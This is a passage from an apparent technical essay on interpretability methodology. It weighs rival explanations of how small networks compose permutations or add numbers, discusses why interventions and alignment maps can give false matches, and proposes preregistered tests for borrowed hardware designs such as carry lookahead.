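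Suppose a neuron detects whether ab sends 1 to 5. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the numbers 1 to 5. From b it receives the value of the number that b sends 1 to, and from a it receives minus the value of the number that a sends to 5. If b sends 1 to 2 and a sends 2 to 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If a sends 4 to 5 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron becomes active and raises the scores of answers that do not send 1 to 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed becomes active when the first neuron's total is negative. Neurons for all 25 pairs of starting number and destination can together identify any permutation.

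Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They compared each neuron with every subgroup (156 for five objects). For most neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Searching this many subgroups could produce a weak match by chance, but hardly one this close. Removing the neurons that didn't follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

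### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm was also consistent with cosets. For the standard representation, the two accounts predict the same network scores, apart from a constant. In the matrix account, the trace for a candidate c is the number of positions on which ab and c agree, minus 1. The correct answer gets 5 − 1 = 4, and an answer that differs by one swap gets 3 − 1 = 2. In the coset account, a candidate's score depends on how many of the 25 cosets contain both ab and c, which is also the number of positions on which they agree.

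The team also changed the networks to test the coset account. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, addition modulo 53 has no cosets of intermediate size, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
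|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects go in the same direction in both columns. Replacing each neuron's activation function with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had called this "a very strange property" that the matrix algorithm does not predict, but it also occurs without cosets. The interventions were worth doing because they could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly.

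Each team did observe one thing that the other's account doesn't explain. The matrix algorithm doesn't explain why a neuron's input is constant on cosets, and the coset account doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one representation, since a function that is constant on cosets can mix several.

### A combined account and a stricter test

Wu and colleagues found a structure that produces both observations. The standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and every permutation's matrix only rearranges them. A neuron measures these vectors along a fixed direction, which gives five values, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example. Its input is constant on cosets because there are only five values, and it belongs to one representation because the matrices move the vectors. Wu and colleagues also prove that a list of weights has both properties only if it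 has this form. They found that the neurons all use the same direction and that each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors has at least one neuron.

This explains a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues reported. They had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but networks learned the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable set for the other representation has ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons, while the standard representation needs 25. The failed expectation was useful because Chughtai and colleagues published it. But the new explanation came after the fact, so a better test would be to predict, before training, which representations networks prefer for a different group. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) extends the task to expressions such as aba⁻¹, using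 a construction that needs only the multiplication table and the way the group rearranges the inputs.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues measured how much of a network's accuracy they could prove using each one. They built an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized scores. If the correct answer's margin in the idealized network is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right. The combined account implies that all 14,400 pairs of inputs have the same margin, so they had to check only one pair in the idealized network.

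The researchers trained 100 networks. Using the combined account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. Using the coset account, they could prove no minimum accuracy above 0 per cent for any of the 100. This is weaker evidence against cosets than it seems, because the proof had to assume the worst wherever the coset account left the network's behaviour unspecified, and the researchers concede that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

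The combined account also proved nothing for about half the networks. Many of these lacked some of the 25 pairs or used more than one direction. Yet all 100 networks had passed the earlier tests for cosets and single representations. Researchers relying on those tests alone would have accepted explanations of networks that nobody yet fully understands.

### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change our opinion of two rival hypotheses:

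new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first / probability under the second)

Suppose we start with even odds between cosets and the matrix algorithm, and then learn that the absolute value lowers the loss. If we think this result has a probability of 0.9 under cosets and 0.1 under the matrix algorithm, the odds become 9 to 1 for cosets. After seeing the same result in networks that can't use cosets, we might raise the second probability to 0.9. The ratio is then 1, and the odds go back to even. (The probabilities are only illustrative.)

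The same rule shows why a match with a hardware design means little if we chose the design afterwards. Suppose a catalogue contains twenty designs, and each has a 10 per cent chance of resembling a given network by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Suppose the catalogue is equally likely to be a useful guide to networks or useless. Even if a useful catalogue always contained a match, finding one would multiply the odds that it is useful by only 1/0.88, or 1.14, raising the probability from 50 to 53 per cent. If instead we name one design in advance, and a useful guide would be right half the time, a match multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1 = 5, raising the probability from 50 to 83 per cent.

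Real designs overlap, so the chances of a match aren't independent. For example, ripple-carry and lookahead adders both use generate and propagate signals. The catalogue therefore contains fewer than twenty separate opportunities for a match, but a researcher who accepts a match in the encoding, the division of the task or the individual steps has up to three opportunities for each design.

Researchers should also update the odds when the design named in advance doesn't match, multiplying them by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Ten predictions from a useless catalogue would produce one match on average. If researchers published only that match, readers would wrongly multiply the odds by 5.

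### Can experiments single out one mechanism?

So far we have assumed that enough experiments would leave only one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, the operation that gives the units digit when we add two bits. There are several ways to build it from simpler gates, including

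(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. They required every intervention on a step to have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different ways in total to match their steps to groups of neurons. Starting instead from the network, the researchers found 85 parts that could compute XOR on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates per part.

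Larger networks had more interpretations. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for arithmetic. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain both copies, as the addition models of Quirke and colleagues do. XOR also has only four inputs apart from added noise, while two accounts of addition might differ on any of ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, so size alone may not solve the problem.

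Some differing interpretations of a network are compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network can have more than one interpretation, because each depends on its level of detail. "It adds remainders" and "it turns an angle" can both be true of the same network. But Méloux and colleagues held the level of detail fixed, so differences in detail don't explain their result.

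In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identified another source of false matches. Researchers often use an alignment map, which translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues used on Llama, learns such a map, normally a linear one. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm matches every network that solves the task.

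They then tested this on language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With a flexible map, interventions on untrained models produced the predicted name 100 per cent of the time, although these models can't do the task. The activations of an untrained model still contain nearly all the information in the sentence, and a flexible map can do the remaining computation. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

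Restricting the map to linear functions helps but doesn't fully prevent false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps imitate the variable a researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features. With a more flexible type of map, the subject's gender appeared to control whether a verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even a perfect match under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network a variable is represented.

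*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts Sutter and colleagues' theorem but denies that it makes all explanations equally good. The paper argues that a network may implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, but we usually want to predict what the network will do on inputs we haven't tried, and a contrived map gives little help with that. It cites research on models that judge whether a price lies between two limits. When researchers could locate the algorithm's variables with a linear map, this helped them predict whether a model would still succeed when the prices were in another currency.

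This is the right standard for hypotheses taken from hardware, since their purpose is to predict. The new inputs must differ in kind from the old ones, because Sutter and colleagues also tested their maps on held-out examples and the flexible maps still passed. Quirke and Barez met the standard when they correctly predicted which carries would cause errors in their one-layer model.

### The case for prior hypotheses

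Examining networks without a hypothesis would not eliminate confirmation bias, because every method of analysis favours some answers. A linear probe finds only information that a linear function can extract, and a Fourier transform finds waves only if the numbers are in a suitable order. For multiplication modulo a prime, *The Discrete-Log Clock* took that order from number theory, not from the network.

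Prior knowledge also makes some searches possible. Stander and colleagues could compare each neuron with all 156 subgroups only because mathematicians had already listed them. Wu and colleagues say they guessed an important relation between the input and output weights by analogy with a network for modular addition, then confirmed it in the weights. Some tests begin with a candidate algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose the candidates. A catalogue of hardware designs is one source, and it includes competitors to the algorithm a researcher favours.

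### A test for borrowed designs

To test a borrowed design fairly, a researcher should write down several rival schemes before the analysis, along with the possibility that none of them is right. The researcher should then work out where the schemes predict different errors or different effects of an intervention, and decide what result would count as evidence for each.

We can apply this to the unsettled question of how the accurate two-layer addition models find the leading digit. Carry lookahead is the borrowed hypothesis. The models might instead copy the state of the nearest column that doesn't add up to 9, add up the carry states with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or estimate the whole sum and compare it with 100,000.

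Testing whether a network makes more errors on sums such as 44444 + 55556 would tell us little about whether it passes carries from column to column. When the four left-hand columns each add up to 9, the total lies between 99,990 and 100,008, so a network that compared the total with 100,000 would make more errors on the same sums as one that had trouble passing a carry along.

A more useful test compares sums whose first column already produces the carry. In 50000 + 50000, 55555 + 55555 and 90000 + 90000, lookahead and copying can both settle the leading digit from that column alone. The weighted scheme gives 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/32 = 1/32 for 50000 + 50000 and for 90000 + 90000, but 31/32 for 55555 + 55555. The totals are 100,000, 111,110 and 180,000, so the first sum should be hardest and the last easiest for a network that compares totals. Accurate models rarely make mistakes, so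 the researcher should measure how far the model's score for a leading 1 exceeds its score for a leading 0.

A further experiment would prevent later positions from reading the digits in the four columns of 44444 + 55556 that each sum to 9. If the network uses lookahead, the carry should disappear, because lookahead uses those digits to determine that the columns pass the carry on. If it uses copying or the weighted scheme, the carry should remain, because copying skips those columns and the weighted scheme counts them as 0.

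| Scheme | Margin for 50000 + 50000 compared with 55555 + 55555 | Compared with 90000 + 90000 | Carry in 44444 + 55556 with the 9s hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry lookahead | Similar | Similar | Lost |
| Copy the deciding column | Similar | Similar | Kept |
| Weighted carry states | Narrower | Similar | Kept |
| Compare the total with 100,000 | Narrower | Narrower | Lost |
| None of these | Any other combination | | |

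Round numbers may be unusual in other ways, so each group should also include sums such as 50102 + 50310, which has the same carry states as 50000 + 50000. Hiding columns may itself disrupt the network. To check for this, the researcher can hide the four right-hand columns of 50000 + 50000, because this should leave the carry in place under all four schemes.

The criteria must be exact. "Narrower" could mean a median margin of at most half, and "lost" could mean that the leading digit changes in at least 80 per cent of the sums. The researcher must also fix the details of each scheme in advance. If each weight were a tenth of the one before instead of half, 50000 + 50000 would have 80 per cent of the margin of 55555 + 55555, and the weighted scheme would predict the same results as copying. A researcher who chose the weights after seeing the results could claim that the scheme had predicted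 either row of the table.

After working out the method on a few networks, the researcher should apply it unchanged to perhaps ten new ones, trained from different random starting points. The researcher should also run the same analysis on untrained networks with the same architecture. If the untrained networks show similar differences in margin, the differences in the trained networks don't come from anything they learned.

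The report should then give the result for every network, because the new ones may not all use the same scheme. Only about half of the permutation networks fitted the combined account. If eight of the ten new networks copied the deciding column, the experiment would have explained most of them, but the carry lookahead prediction would still have been wrong.
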